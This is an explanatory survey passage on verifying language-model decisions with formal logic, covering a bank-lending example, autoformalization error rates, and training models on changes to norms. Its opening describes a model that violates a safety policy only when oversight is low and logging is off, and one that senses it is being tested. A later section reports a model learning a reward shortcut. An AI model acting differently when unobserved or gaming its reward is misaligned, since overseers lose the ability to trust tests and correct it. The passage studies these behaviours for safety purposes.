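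The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one scenario illustrated by Zhong and colleagues, the model violates a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An investigator who keeps logging on would never see a violation, however many tests they ran. If the rule were readable, a solver would find the violation and report "logging off" as part of the counterexample.

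In that illustration, logging is a labelled field that an investigator could change. A real model might pick up on something subtler, such as an unrealistic name or an unusually tidy letter. Karvonen and colleagues give a model's unspoken awareness of being tested as an example of a cause that no clean change to the prompt can isolate. An investigator can remove whatever looks artificial, but can't check directly that the model no longer suspects a test. Developers use interpretability tools to find out whether it does, because nothing else can answer that question. Three such tools failed on easier questions, which is a reason for caution.

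### Moving the rules into a readable layer

The bank could avoid many of these problems by not letting the language model make the decision. The model would only extract the income, debt ratio and years of employment from the letter, and the old program would apply the rule, much as in Leonelli's proposal for a Bayesian network. Alternatively, the model could propose a decision, and a separate program could block any proposal that broke the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules of this kind for AI agents, written in a logic language called Datalog.

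If every decision has to pass through the rules, a proof about the rules shows limits on what the whole system can do, however the language model behaves. As with the Bayesian network, the proof still depends on the language model reading the facts correctly. A program that can only block decisions is better suited to prohibitions than to obligations, because it can stop a forbidden loan but can't grant one that the model has wrongly refused.

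Someone has to write the rules in logic, and companies increasingly use language models for this too. Amazon already offers a product that does this, Automated Reasoning checks, according to *VERAFI* (2025). *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) applies the approach to chatbots. It translates questions and answers into a solver's language to keep replies consistent with policy documents. A mistranslated reply could pass the check even if the policy were perfectly formalized.

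### How often the translation goes wrong

Habib and colleagues used a language model to help translate 714 sentences about who may do what in a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system into access rules. The model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and an ordinary program turned the templates into rules. The researchers judged 95.7% of the results faithful to their sentences, although only 77% had no problems at all. Of the 31 errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty as a statement that one thing contains another. Another seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, and four left out a condition.

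Checking that the rules are well formed catches few such mistakes. In an earlier experiment, the researchers planted 120 errors that gave someone too much access, for example to a patient's whole record instead of an identification number. Structural tests found only 11. A better check turns each rule back into an English sentence and asks a language model whether the original sentence states it. This check flagged 10.5% of the 714 sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 real errors.

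A correct translation can still lose conditions when a computer enforces it. The software that Habib and colleagues used can't check conditions such as "before registration closes", so it granted 98 of 715 permissions more widely than the text allowed. Their stricter version omits conditional permissions and leaves the application to check them. An investigator should therefore query the rules as the software enforces them.

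Legal text seems harder. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had language models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver found the two formulas equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Up to three rounds of repair raised this to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife with the best combination of models.

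Two formulas can agree and still both be wrong, because the English version will probably leave out any condition that the first formula left out. A separate program that compares the meanings of sentences flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed, but Amrollahi and colleagues warn that this program is unreliable on legal text. The rules that no repair could fix tended to involve nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depended on another quantity, or concepts missing from the vocabulary the researchers had prepared.

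Disagreement between translations can also expose wording that has more than one reading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes checking safety requirements for a dialysis machine this way, by translating them several times with the randomness turned up.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) accept that there may be no formula that matches the intended meaning exactly, and aim for one that errs in a known direction. Suppose the bank's policy forbids loans to "heavily indebted" people, and a language model suggests caps of 50%, 60% and 70%. A solver can rank these by strictness. A cap is safe to enforce if everyone it admits is acceptable under the policy, even if it also turns away some acceptable applicants. A cap is safe to rely on if the policy rules out everyone above it.

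To find a formula that is safe to enforce, the method starts with a strict cap that a language model has accepted as sufficient, here 50%. It moves to 60% only if the language model confirms that applicants between 50% and 60% are acceptable as well. To find a formula that is safe to rely on, it works from the loosest cap towards stricter ones. If neither search gets past its starting point, the remaining doubt is itself a formula,

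50 < r ≤ 70

which tells the bank's managers exactly which applicants they need to discuss. In the meantime, if a solver proves that the lending rule never approves anyone above 50%, the rule complies with the policy wherever in that range the managers draw the line.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the method is safe as long as the language model never wrongly confirms a step. If the model wrongly rejects one, the result is only stricter or looser than necessary. Experts judged the formulas for 20 security statements at Amazon Web Services. Picking the most common candidate was unsafe in 25% of cases, and letting a language model pick the most consistent one was unsafe in 10%. Acar and Goldweber's method was safe in all 20. That small sample is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%, and they found at least three unsafe results in 152 further statements.

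People still have to review the finished rules, and asking a language model to explain them is risky. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that such explanations are fluent but imprecise. The paper's tool calculates which requests a policy allows and uses a language model only to simplify the description. It rejects the simplified version if it differs too much from the calculated one. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of checking a policy change from 39% to 93%.

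### Training a model on changes to norms

A solver can also produce training material. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) trained small language models on artificial sets of facts, rules and priorities, using a solver to supply every correct answer. In one example, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue and wants to enter an archive. One rule forbids apprentices to enter, another permits entry for emergency rescues, and the second takes priority, so Alice may enter. Removing the priority leaves the conflict unresolved, removing the emergency means Alice may not enter, and adding an irrelevant fact should change nothing.

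A model that Zhang trained only on final answers got every answer right but never gave a fully correct explanation of why a given wrong answer was wrong. Adding correct justifications to the training didn't help. When Zhang also added examples of how to reject wrong answers, 95% of the model's explanations were correct.

In the next task, the model had to compare two versions of a situation, name the kind of change (a reordering, an irrelevant addition, a change to a decisive fact or a change to a priority) and list its effects on the answer and the supporting arguments. Zhang trained Qwen3-4B with three different rewards and tested it on new situations of familiar types.

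| What the training rewarded | Kind of change correct | Effect on the answer correct | All effects correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completely correct record | 60.8% | 61.0% | 43.1% |
| The effect on the answer | 54.0% | 74.3% | 43.5% |
| Partly correct records too | 59.4% | 74.7% | 44.3% |

Rewarding the model only for correctly reporting the effect on the answer taught it the shortcut of reporting a substantive change more often, even when the facts had only been reordered. Giving credit for partly correct records prevented most of this, but under every reward the models listed the effects completely and correctly less than half the time. They also still had trouble telling a reordering from an irrelevant addition.

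The skill didn't transfer to new kinds of structure, such as chains of priorities. On these, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, named the right kind of change in 25.8% of cases, whether or not its training had rewarded partly correct records. Guessing among the four kinds would give 25%.

When rules are already written in formal logic, the solver that graded these answers can answer the questions itself. A trained model would be more useful for norms that nobody has formalized, but Zhang tested only prompts generated from formal rules.
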